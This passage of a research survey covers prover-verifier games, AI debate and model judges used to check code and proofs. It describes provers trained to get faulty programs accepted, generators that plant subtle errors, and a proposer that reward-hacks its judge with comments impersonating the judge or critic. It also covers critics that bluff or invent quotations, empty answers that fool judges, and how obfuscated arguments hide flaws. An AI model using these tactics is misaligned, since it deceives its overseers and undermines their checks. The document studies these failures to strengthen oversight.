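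The verifier in the 2021 game cannot ask about a point. But that game would also have had a perfect proof if messages here had been long enough for the prover to send the complete relabelling. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether one long message is worse than a conversation. The failure with two provers is more informative. In theory, that protocol can handle the largest class of problems, and the verifier could have asked both provers the same simple question, but training with an extra player was harder and didn't find this solution.

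The networks also needed a lot of data for such a small problem. The single-prover protocol improved abruptly when the dataset reached about 10,000 pairs. In the zero-knowledge version, the prover tended to leak less information when its loss gave more weight to secrecy.

### Checking code

In the second experiment, which was closer to the intended use, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program solved a problem described in English. The problems came from APPS, a collection of coding challenges with tests and human-written solutions. For each of 4,877 problems, Hammond and Adam-Day kept one correct solution and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into another. They kept only faulty programs that were still valid Python and failed at least one test.

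The bugs were small. Half of them changed no more than seven characters, and one published example changes a single 4 to a 5.

GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifiers. In the single-prover protocol, the prover was told to get the program accepted whether or not it was correct. The verifier was told there was a 50 percent chance of a subtle bug. It could ask a limited number of questions, one at a time, before giving its verdict.

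Both models trained by expert iteration, which works as follows:

1. Let the models hold conversations about a tenth of the problems.
2. For each model, keep the conversations in which it earned a reward: a correct verdict for the verifier, or a successful argument for the prover.
3. Add them to those from earlier rounds, and fine-tune the original model on the whole collection.
4. Repeat with the new models, for eight rounds in all.

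Every protocol made the verifier modestly more accurate on new problems than a verifier trained alone. Questioning one or two provers helped most, improving accuracy by around 11 percent (Hammond and Adam-Day don't specify whether they mean percentage points). These verifiers did better mainly because they rejected fewer correct programs.

Training doesn't account for all of the improvement. Before any training, GPT-4o-mini was more accurate at every level of difficulty when it could question GPT-4o than when it worked alone. A conversation with a more capable model may bring up points that the verifier would have missed.

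To estimate worst-case performance, Hammond and Adam-Day ran the trained models ten times on each test program and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. The share of such programs was clearly smaller for most protocols than for the verifier working alone, and it was smallest when the verifier questioned two provers. These failures matter most because a majority vote over repeated runs can't correct them.

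But this is a much weaker test than the theory requires, because soundness must hold against every possible prover, and these verifiers faced only the provers they had trained with. The 2021 researchers and OpenAI froze their finished verifiers and trained new provers to fool them, but nobody did that here.

### A verifier that learns to reject

Expert iteration also made the verifier working alone and the one judging debates reject more programs, though both already rejected most of them. Suppose a verifier sees 100 correct and 100 faulty programs and rejects 90 percent of each. Its correct verdicts are 90 rejections and 10 acceptances. If the training data includes only these verdicts, the model learns that rejecting is nearly always right, although half the programs were correct.

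Debate had this problem partly because one of its provers argued for rejection. That prover has to point to only one bug, whereas its opponent has to defend the whole program. (Debates with other judges and tasks have given different results.)

Hammond and Adam-Day corrected the imbalance with "stabilised" expert iteration. At the start of training, they replaced the verifier's verdict with the right one in 80 percent of the conversations and kept those conversations whatever the verifier had decided. They then lowered this share steadily to zero.

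| | Effect of stabilised training |
|---|---|
| Rejecting too often | Much reduced |
| Average accuracy, verifier alone | Much higher |
| Average accuracy, interactive protocols | Small changes, some up and some down |
| Programs on which the verifier always fails | Fewer with every protocol, and debate did particularly well |

These results make the 11 percent gain less impressive. A flaw in training had held back the verifier working alone, and fixing it raised that verifier's accuracy much more than it raised the accuracy of the interactive protocols. Some of the apparent benefit of asking questions therefore came from avoiding this flaw. The improvement on the worst cases also came from a change in the training data, not in the protocols.

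### What the verifier asked

The published conversations suggest another reason the gains were modest. After training, one verifier asked whether a program would return the correct output for a one-element list, and the prover replied that it would. The verifier asked three more questions of this kind, received similar answers, and accepted the program.

A prover defending a faulty program could have given the same answers. In the coin-tossing test, the verifier asks a question whose answer it already knows, and the prover can answer only if its claim is true. Here the verifier asked for explanations it couldn't easily check. The verifier might do better to give the prover a small input and ask for the value of each variable after every line, since even a weak verifier could check some of those steps. The models were free to discover such questions, but eight rounds of expert iteration can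 only reinforce questions that the verifier already asks.

GPT-4o is also an old model. Shu and colleagues tested ten newer models as provers, using verifiers that followed fixed, proven rules. Their benchmark includes 40 problems that require several rounds of conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 21 of them on average, and the less capable GPT-5.6 Terra passed about 9. All the claims were true, so these were failures of completeness, meaning that a prover with every reason to cooperate still couldn't get a true claim accepted.

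In 44 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs, the model made practical mistakes in following the protocol or using its tools that had little to do with mathematics. Terra passed 22 problems instead of 9 when its instructions explained how the particular case was constructed and suggested a strategy. The researchers kept only problems that at least one weaker model had failed, which affects the pass rates. Still, the results cast doubt on the assumption that a capable prover can always supply the proof when one exists.

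### Theory that the experiments left out

The experiments used few of the ideas that distinguish the new theory from the old. Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that they trained the graph networks without the more advanced methods for worst-case losses and Stackelberg equilibria. They trained each network separately with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for its prover. In the code experiment they replaced reinforcement learning with expert iteration, which trains a model only to imitate successful conversations and gives it no direct signal about its failures.

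The experiments therefore show that asking questions can help, but they don't test whether training for the theorem's equilibria would make the verifier more robust. Hammond and Adam-Day also note that two tasks can't represent everything people use AI systems for.

### Training a model to mislead

Hammond and Adam-Day warn that prover-verifier games involve training a powerful model to at least partly deceive a weaker one. They think this could lead to models that manipulate people, even if those models were only trained to deceive other AI systems.

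The code experiment shows how this happens. Half the programs were faulty, and the prover succeeded whenever the verifier accepted a program. The next prover was then trained to imitate the successful conversations. The prover's instructions told it to keep arguing for acceptance "no matter what", because this was the only way to make the verifier robust.

In OpenAI's game, the model received separate instructions for being helpful and for being sneaky, so a developer could at least leave out the sneaky ones when deploying it. Hammond and Adam-Day trained their code prover for only one role, defending every program. A developer who deployed it would give users a model that had learned to argue for faulty code in the same way as for correct code.

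It would be safer to keep the verifier and discard the prover. If the verifier is sound, it should work with any prover, including one that has never been rewarded for deception. But a replacement prover may not answer this verifier's questions well enough to get correct programs accepted. Training it only on correct programs would teach it to do so without rewarding it for lies. This would protect users from the prover trained to deceive, but the developer would still have to create that prover and keep it from being copied or misused.

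## Critics trained against models that plant errors

Kirchner and colleagues suggested using their sneaky prover to write flawed solutions for training critics. In *SPC* (short for "self-play critic"), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a game between two models over single solution steps. The sneaky generator takes a correct step and rewrites it with a subtle mistake. The critic reads the problem and the solution so far, writes a short analysis and judges whether the latest step is correct. Both start as copies of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the critic is no weaker than the generator. A developer can discard the sneaky generator after training because it never has to answer users' questions.

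### Confirming that a planted step does harm

This game needs a label for each step, which a program that compares final answers can't supply directly. Chen and colleagues get the labels by finishing the solution twice over:

1. Take a solution with the right answer, written by one of three open models, and pick one of its steps at random.
2. Have the sneaky generator choose one of five kinds of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition, and rewrite the step.
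3. Have the open model finish the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one.
4. Keep the pair only if the model reaches the right answer at least 75 percent of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.

A step that passes this strict test is very probably wrong, although a true but confusing step could occasionally pass. Because the test depends on final answers, it discards a false step if the solver notices and corrects it, or if the mistake leaves the answer unchanged. The critic therefore gets little practice with invalid steps that lead to true conclusions, a common problem in proofs.

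The game itself doesn't need people to label steps, as Chen and colleagues say, but their preparation for it used such labels. They first trained both models on examples from PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset in which people judged 800,000 steps, and used those judgments to select about 21,800 sample critiques.

### Rewards and a well-matched opponent

The critic gets 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Its training data also includes correct steps, so it can't succeed by rejecting everything. The sneaky generator gets 1 if its step makes the solver fail and the critic accepts the step, and −1 otherwise.

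Both conditions mattered. Before the game, 21.5 percent of the generator's altered steps caused the solver to fail. When Chen and colleagues trained the generator without a penalty for harmless steps, the share fell to 12.1 percent.

The game also worked badly when one side was much stronger. After one round of training, the new generator fooled the original critic 32.5 percent of the time but the new critic only 13.2 percent. Training on data from matches between the new generator and the new critic lowered the critic's average score on one benchmark from 76.8 to 72.0 percent, possibly because of overfitting. When Chen and colleagues instead matched the new generator against the original critic, the score rose to 77.7 percent.

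The fall from 32.5 to 13.2 percent is the best evidence that the critic's gains carry over to a new generator, since the new critic had not trained on the steps of the generator in that test. But that generator had learned to fool only the old critic. Chen and colleagues did not freeze the finished critic and train a new generator against it, which OpenAI did with its verifiers.

### What the critic learned to catch

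Chen and colleagues tested the critic on three benchmarks in which people had labelled steps from models' solutions. Half the steps in each test were wrong. On ProcessBench, which has solutions from 12 models, the critic's average score rose from 70.8 percent before the game to 77.7 percent after two rounds. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 75.2 percent without this training. The other two benchmarks have separate figures for wrong and correct steps:

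| Benchmark | Wrong steps caught, before | Wrong steps caught, after | Correct steps accepted, before | Correct steps accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 74.2% | 76.9% | 67.8% | 74.8% |
| DeltaBench | 64.0% | 52.8% | 45.9% | 68.2% |

DeltaBench contains the long reasoning of models such as DeepSeek R1, so it is the closest of the three to current practice. The critic's average there rose from 54.9 to 60.5 percent, but only because it accepted more correct steps, which the earlier theory calls completeness. Its soundness got worse, as it missed 47 percent of the wrong steps, up from 36 percent before the game.

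A more lenient critic can still usefully guide a solver. Chen and colleagues had the critic check each step as a solver wrote it, and the solver rewrote rejected steps up to five times. This raised a 32-billion-parameter solver's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 78.0 to 83.0 percent. The critic was much smaller than the solver, but the solver was not trying to deceive it.

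### A saboteur that works from reference solutions

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a similar pair of models without having a solver finish each problem. Their checker is a process reward model, which scores individual steps. Both models are based on Llama-3.1-8B, so here too the checker is as large as its opponent.

The generator alters steps from the dataset's reference solutions. A program then decides whether each altered step is wrong by comparing its text, nouns, numbers and order of operations with those of the reference. The generator gets a reward of 1 for a wrong step that the checker accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the checker catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct.

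This test can detect a false step that doesn't change the final answer. In a published calculus example, a solver cancelled a factor equal to zero and still got the expected answer. The trained checker flagged the step, while an earlier reward model, ReST-MCTS, accepted it. However, the test could mistake a true step for an error if the step looks unlike the reference. The generator would then earn a point for a true statement, and the checker would lose one for accepting it.

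*LeanPRM* (2026) uses a more reliable source of labels for a 4-billion-parameter verifier that judges each step of a proof. In its benchmark, a proof counts as correct if a version in Lean compiles and a second model confirms that the written steps match that version. This works only for proofs that can be translated into Lean, and the second model can misjudge the match.

Juneja and colleagues report that their checker made solvers 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average than ReST-MCTS did, but several of their printed averages don't match the scores beside them. Weighting all five benchmarks and all four solvers equally gives a lead of about 2.3 points.

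They also conclude that their method keeps helping larger solvers, while the older method, ReST-MCTS, can fail. This conclusion depends on an average that puts ReST-MCTS 7.6 points below a simple prompting method for one solver. But ReST-MCTS scored higher than the prompting method on four of the five benchmarks and 0.9 points lower on the fifth, so no weighted average of these scores could put it 7.6 points behind.

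The theory behind the method does little to establish soundness. Juneja and colleagues prove that their game has a Nash equilibrium, but the 2021 analysis showed that a Nash equilibrium can have a useless verifier. Juneja and colleagues' convergence argument also assumes that penalising each player for moving too far from its starting behaviour is enough, which is not true in general if each player's reward depends strongly on what the other does. They don't claim to have found the equilibrium in practice.

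The trained checker still often accepted steps that used a theorem without meeting its conditions. In one case, it accepted a solution that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose terms didn't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator was too small to produce convincing errors of this kind, so the checker rarely saw them in training. A more capable attacker might find many such gaps, but the researchers did not train one against the finished checker.

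### Grading proofs without a saboteur

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a verifier on graded proofs instead. In the system that Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the verifier reads a complete proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. A rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. Mathematicians graded the first training proofs on the same scale. If *s* is their score and *s*′ the verifier's, the verifier earns

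R_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

Under this reward, a verifier that scores a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if it invents the fault. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They trained it on verifier reports that mathematicians had graded. The verifier's reward then became R_format × R_score × R_meta, where R_format is 1 if the report follows the required layout and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade for the report. On test proofs, the reports' average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier assigned those grades, so the rise is weaker evidence than a fresh review by mathematicians would have been.

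The prover, which Shao and colleagues call the generator, trains on the verifier's score. It also has to review its own proof. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a grade for the review, which depends on whether the review agrees with the verifier and describes real faults. If the layout is correct and the description of the faults gets full marks, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
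|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover always gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for denying it, and a still higher reward for repairing it. But a flawed proof that the verifier wrongly accepts also earns 1.00. Although the prover isn't instructed to deceive, its reward resembles the score-only reward in OpenAI's experiments, and it can learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

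Shao and colleagues respond by training the verifier on the prover's new proofs. They automated the labelling as follows:

1. Have the verifier review each proof many times.
2. Have the meta-verifier check every review that reports a fault, several times over, and keep the review if most checks confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed reviews agree on the lowest score, give the proof that score.
4. If no review reports a real fault, label the proof correct. Discard unclear cases or send them to mathematicians.

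In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if every review misses a flaw, the flawed answer is labelled "correct", and the next verifier learns to accept that flaw. A model trained to plant errors would help here, because whoever asks it to plant an error knows where to look.

The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the results. For each problem, the system wrote at least 64 proofs and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed 64 reviews. Such a long search could also find flawed proofs that the verifier misses, so it is impressive that the proofs of fully solved problems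 passed all 64 reviews and also satisfied the mathematicians. However, the two contests had only 18 problems, and the prover was trying to write valid proofs rather than plant errors.

### One model in both roles

DeepSeek's verifier isn't weaker than its prover. The prover starts training from the verifier's weights, and in the contests one model both wrote and reviewed the proofs. This setup helps the prover find its own mistakes, but it is little evidence that a weaker model could check its proofs.

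Sharing weights can also make the verdicts less reliable. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a model that grades its own responses during training and can raise its reward by grading more leniently. To counter this, the paper proposes continuing to train the grader on a fixed set of examples with known labels. *V₁* (2026) describes a different failure, in which the model writes empty or obviously wrong solutions because they are easy to grade correctly.

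Two other systems use a critic but no model that plants errors. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) trains a discriminator, which judges short sections of reasoning, alongside the model that writes them. One 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.3 points on a competition benchmark. *RLAC* (2025) has the critic name the most likely fault in a factual text or a program, and an outside check determines whether the fault is real. As with DeepSeek's meta-verifier, the critic can't win by inventing faults. The experiments on both systems mainly measure whether the writer improves, not whether the critic can resist being fooled by a new deceptive model.

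### How often model judges accept flawed proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models judge university-level proofs, using 888 model-written proofs labelled by experts with doctoral-level training. The researchers chose plausible proofs on which an earlier verifier gave inconsistent verdicts, so models would probably make fewer errors judging ordinary proofs.

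| Judge | Flawed proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

These figures are generous because a judge gets credit for rejecting a flawed proof even if it gives the wrong reason. When Kong and colleagues also required an acceptable reason, the share of flawed proofs counted as rejected fell by 12.3 points on average.

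Their remedy combines a second-level check like DeepSeek's, more expert labels, extra valid proofs, and a rule that accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate reviews. With these changes, a 35-billion-parameter verifier tested on 94 proofs kept out of training accepted 15.0 percent of the flawed proofs, down from 48.4 percent, and slightly more of the valid ones than before.

The eight-review rule accounted for the last part of that fall, from 23.0 to 15.0 percent. If each review had an independent 23 percent chance of missing the flaw, a flawed proof would pass all eight less than once in 100,000 times. The verifier evidently made the same mistakes on the same proofs, and more reviews would do little to correct them.

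Research-level mathematics gives similar results. In *LemmaBench* (2026), human experts agreed with only 67 to 83 percent of the proofs that a model judge had accepted.

### Judging steps or whole proofs

A verdict on each step shows the reader where to look and gives the prover more to learn from than a single score. But some flaws aren't in any one step. Of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, Kong and colleagues attributed 22 percent to structural errors, such as an incomplete argument. A critic like the one in *SPC*, which is given only the solution so far, can't determine whether a missing case will appear later.

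Kong and colleagues found that models' proofs often contain a harmless slip before a serious failure, so the first error may not be the decisive one. They therefore had experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. Without this distinction, a judge that checks every step can be too strict. In the *LemmaBench* experiments, a step-by-step judge tended to reject proofs for imprecision that people would consider insignificant.

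DeepSeek's three-level score handles this reasonably well because it allows for a sound proof with small faults. A sensible combination would check the steps first and then judge whether together they prove the claim.

### Accepting answers with nothing in them

Some judges fail on much easier cases. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave model judges a question, the correct answer, and a response that didn't attempt a solution. On average, GPT-4o accepted such responses 14.6 percent of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4 percent, and Llama-3-70B 80.6 percent. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote didn't reliably help.

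The problem became apparent when a model in training began to give almost only empty responses because its judge kept rewarding them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which compares results from many studies of such training, concludes that whether a model can exploit a judge's error matters more than how often the error occurs. A judge with high average accuracy can therefore still ruin a training run.

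Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 responses without useful content, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this mix accepted only 0.1 percent of the contentless test responses, none of which had appeared in the added examples. It still agreed closely with people on normal answers. This method takes little effort and effectively fixes a known weakness, but the experiment doesn't test the judge on well-written false arguments.

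### Whether the checker can be weaker

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared small open models with leading ones at checking olympiad proofs that people had graded. The smaller models were up to about 10 percent less accurate and up to 25 percent less consistent when asked again. Most of their extra mistakes were accepting flawed proofs. They sometimes repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, or filled a gap themselves without counting it as a fault.

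Better instructions removed much of the difference. Naik and colleagues collected 12 verdicts on each proof, using eight prompts, and accepted the proof if at least eight verdicts were favourable. One prompt told the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. On one benchmark, this procedure raised the balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on valid and on flawed proofs) of a 35-billion-parameter model from 75.5 to 85.2 percent, about as high as that of the leading models.

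Kong and colleagues' results are less encouraging about weak checkers. Across 11 models, those better at writing proofs also tended to be better at rejecting flawed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The proofs in their study were more advanced, and small models may lack the mathematics needed to check them.

Neither comparison included a prover that was trying to deceive. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tested one, having Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend wrong answers to graduate-level science questions before the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku had no special training as a verifier and could question Sonnet for up to 12 rounds. It accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs, and in 18 of 198 when Sonnet was told that the verifier was smaller and to keep its defence convincing. These are low rates for an untrained checker, but Haiku may have already known many of the answers.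 Sonnet was also only following instructions, whereas the saboteurs in the training games learned from every failed attempt.

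## Long arguments whose flaw cannot be located

The saboteurs in these training games put an error into a chosen step, so at least one party knows where it is. But a dishonest prover can also write an argument whose flaw it couldn't find itself. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this an obfuscated argument, a long case for a false conclusion in which almost every step is true, every step looks plausible, and neither side knows which step is wrong.

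The problem came up in debates between people. Two debaters argued about a physics question, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, in front of a judge who knew less physics. To qualify, judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition ensured that the debate questions, which were harder, were beyond them.

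Each debate worked its way down a tree of claims:

1. The debaters stated the claims that supported their answers.
2. They objected to each other's claims.
3. One disputed claim became the topic of the next round, where the debaters broke it into smaller claims.
4. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

Barnes and Christiano changed the rules several times to stop dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning was convenient, so they let the opponent question a copy of the debater as it was when it made the statement. In the human debates, a teammate who had read only that far stood in for the copy. They found no rule change that stopped obfuscated arguments.

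### How to hide a flaw from yourself

One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. A quick test shows that it is composite without finding any factors. A dishonest debater who denies this can pick some number *X* and make two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X*.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than *X*.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't tell which without knowing something about where the factors are. Anyone who could always tell would be able to factor the number. If the debate moves to narrower ranges, the honest debater has the same difficulty each time, and a judge who checks one of the ranges will almost certainly find no factor in it.

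Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular argument to work, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a flaw means little. They worried more about their physics questions, about things like an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, every question they were studying allowed an obfuscated argument that looked just like an honest one.

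Their recipe is for the debater to pick a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. In formal logic, a debater defending a false statement *F* can choose a statement *A* with even odds of being true, and assert both "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*". If *A* is true, only the second assertion is false, and if *A* is false, only the first is. Splitting both assertions in a similar way gives four, of which one is false. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 assertions is false.

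The logic is certain, but the evidence from physics is less certain. Barnes and Christiano did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so that evidence rests mostly on the experience of the people in the project.

### What a spot check can find

Suppose a single prover sends an argument of 100 steps. The verifier has time to check five of them, chosen at random, and always recognises a bad step when it reads one. If only one step is bad, the verifier has a 5 percent chance of finding it.

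| Bad steps out of 100 | Chance that five checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95 |
| 5 | 23% | 45 |
| 20 | 68% | 13 |

If only one step of an argument is bad, the verifier has to read almost the whole argument to be likely to find it. But a verifier that reads every step may reject valid arguments. If it wrongly objects to 1 percent of good steps, it will reject a valid 100-step argument 63 percent of the time. In the physics debates, judges often needed to be at least 99 percent confident in a single claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect. Dividing the steps among judges doesn't necessarily help either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw one step of an argument, and judgments of single steps varied so widely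 that the combined verdict was unreliable.

A trained verifier has the same difficulty. OpenAI's game rewarded the sneaky prover for any convincing wrong answer, including one supported by an obfuscated argument whose flaw the prover itself could not locate. The ground-truth label would mark the answer as wrong without identifying the faulty step. The verifier might learn to give low scores to all long arguments, which would make it more sound but also lead it to reject valid proofs. OpenAI's experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem, because a grade-school math solution has only a few steps and the verifier reads all of them.

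Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument checked in this way only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it has many flaws.

### Does it help to hear an opponent?

In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and a weaker judge decides whether to believe it. Debate keeps the same judge and adds an opponent. OpenAI's verifier was like a consultancy judge because it read one solution at a time.

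An opponent who knows where the flaw is can point the judge to it, so the judge needs only one check instead of 95. This doesn't work if the opponent knows only that the conclusion is false, so debate should help with ordinary errors but much less with obfuscated ones.

In early experiments on language tasks, Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) used questions about a text that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and many of their errors in the human consultancies came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues found the benefit with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. These comparisons favoured debate in two ways. The consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, whether or not it would have chosen that answer. The advantage also shrank when the judge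 could read the text, which suggests that the debaters were partly just quoting evidence.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weak judges on mathematics, coding, logic and images, mostly without hiding information from the judges, and got smaller and more mixed gains. In all these studies the debaters were people or models with no training in debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to debate questions about a text, assigning each debater the wrong answer half the time. Judges became more accurate, whereas earlier training of this kind had produced no significant gain.

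Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, removed both advantages. The judge saw the whole problem, and the consultant defended an answer it had produced itself. In their debates, a critic read the solution and could agree or disagree with it. The table gives the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the last column, the judge saw the solution without further argument, much like OpenAI's verifier.

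| Task | Debater / judge | Debate | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
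| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of these eight cases as successes for debate over consultancy. Debate compares less favourably with the last column. In maths, gpt-oss did no better with debate than with the solution alone, so its apparent gain came from consultancy making the judge worse. The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, did better in maths when nobody argued. But the gains on logic puzzles, and on code with the larger Qwen models, are large by either comparison. In their earlier paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, in the pairs that benefited, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate than with consultancy.

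Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Even then, Elasky and colleagues think much of the gain came from judges accepting a better-informed critic's verdicts without scrutiny. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing. This critic was free to agree, unlike the prover in Hammond and Adam-Day's code debates, which always argued for rejection, so the experiment shows the value of a good second opinion more than that of an adversary.

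### Training against a critic

Google DeepMind's Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested what happens when a proposer and a critic both learn from a judge's verdicts. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgments supply the reward. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style maths problems and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The proposer's reward was the share of eight votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. Neither reward used the correct answers.

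| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Reward for the correct answer | 77.3% |

The critic's effect after the peak matters more than the small difference in peak accuracy. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because the proposer learned to exploit the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, these tricks did not become dominant and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is valuable because a developer without answer labels can't tell when to stop training.

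However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Against a weakened judge, it bluffed and invented quotations from the solution. Letting the proposer answer the critique helped against the weakened judge, probably because the debaters had learned to mislead and the judge needed correction more. It did not help in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

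In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues for a client whether or not the client is guilty. The critic's honesty doesn't matter to them, because users will see only the proposer's first answer. But both roles use the same weights, so the model that answers users has also practised bluffing.

In another experiment, closer to the problem of obfuscated arguments, the researchers rewarded the critic based on the correct answers. It soon learned to classify solutions as right or wrong, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. So an honest opponent that knows a conclusion is false may still fail to persuade the judge, even on competition problems that are short compared with the arguments Barnes and Christiano had in mind.

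### Writing out the whole argument

Theorists have tried to find rules under which honesty wins anyway. They treat human judgment as a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. This excludes the method behind Shamir's theorem, which needs a mathematical description of the whole computation. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed AI debate in 2018, avoided this problem by adding a second prover. But their proof assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power and so could always find the flaw.

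*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the debaters to polynomial time. In the simplest case, one debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other reads all of it, predicts how a person would judge each step, and points to one that is wrong. A person then judges only that step. With protocols of this kind, a constant amount of human judgment is enough to check any polynomial-time computation, however long.

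The guarantee assumes that the models predict human judgments very accurately and that the version of the argument people can check is short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the second assumption may fail. A model can have a short argument that another model could follow, while the version a person could check is far too long to produce. The protocol therefore avoids obfuscated arguments by excluding the cases where they are most troublesome. The result is theoretical and comes without a test on trained debaters.

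### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses such arguments by changing the opponent's role. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones. The opponent, called the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks an estimate to challenge and must say whether it is too high or too low.

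The RSA-2048 example shows why this helps. The estimator can give the first claim a probability of 50 percent, and the second a probability of zero if the first is true. Together, these estimates give the false conclusion a probability of zero. To win, the prover would have to determine whether an estimate is too high or too low, which it can't do because it can't locate the factors either.

An honest prover can also have difficulty defending a valid argument. If the argument has 100 steps that must all be true, and an estimator gives each step a 99 percent probability given the earlier ones, the conclusion has a probability of only 37 percent. To defend it, the prover would have to show that each 99 percent should have been 100, which is hard. The protocol therefore requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much.

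The paper requires stability "only for usefulness, not safety". Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument (soundness), but a true claim may not be accepted (a failure of completeness).

The soundness guarantee holds only on average over a set of questions, so it allows failures on a small share of them. It also guarantees only that a winning strategy exists against each dishonest prover. Training still has to find that strategy, which may depend on the prover in a complicated way. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails* (2026), trained language-model agents in this protocol on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

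### One prover and many small judgments

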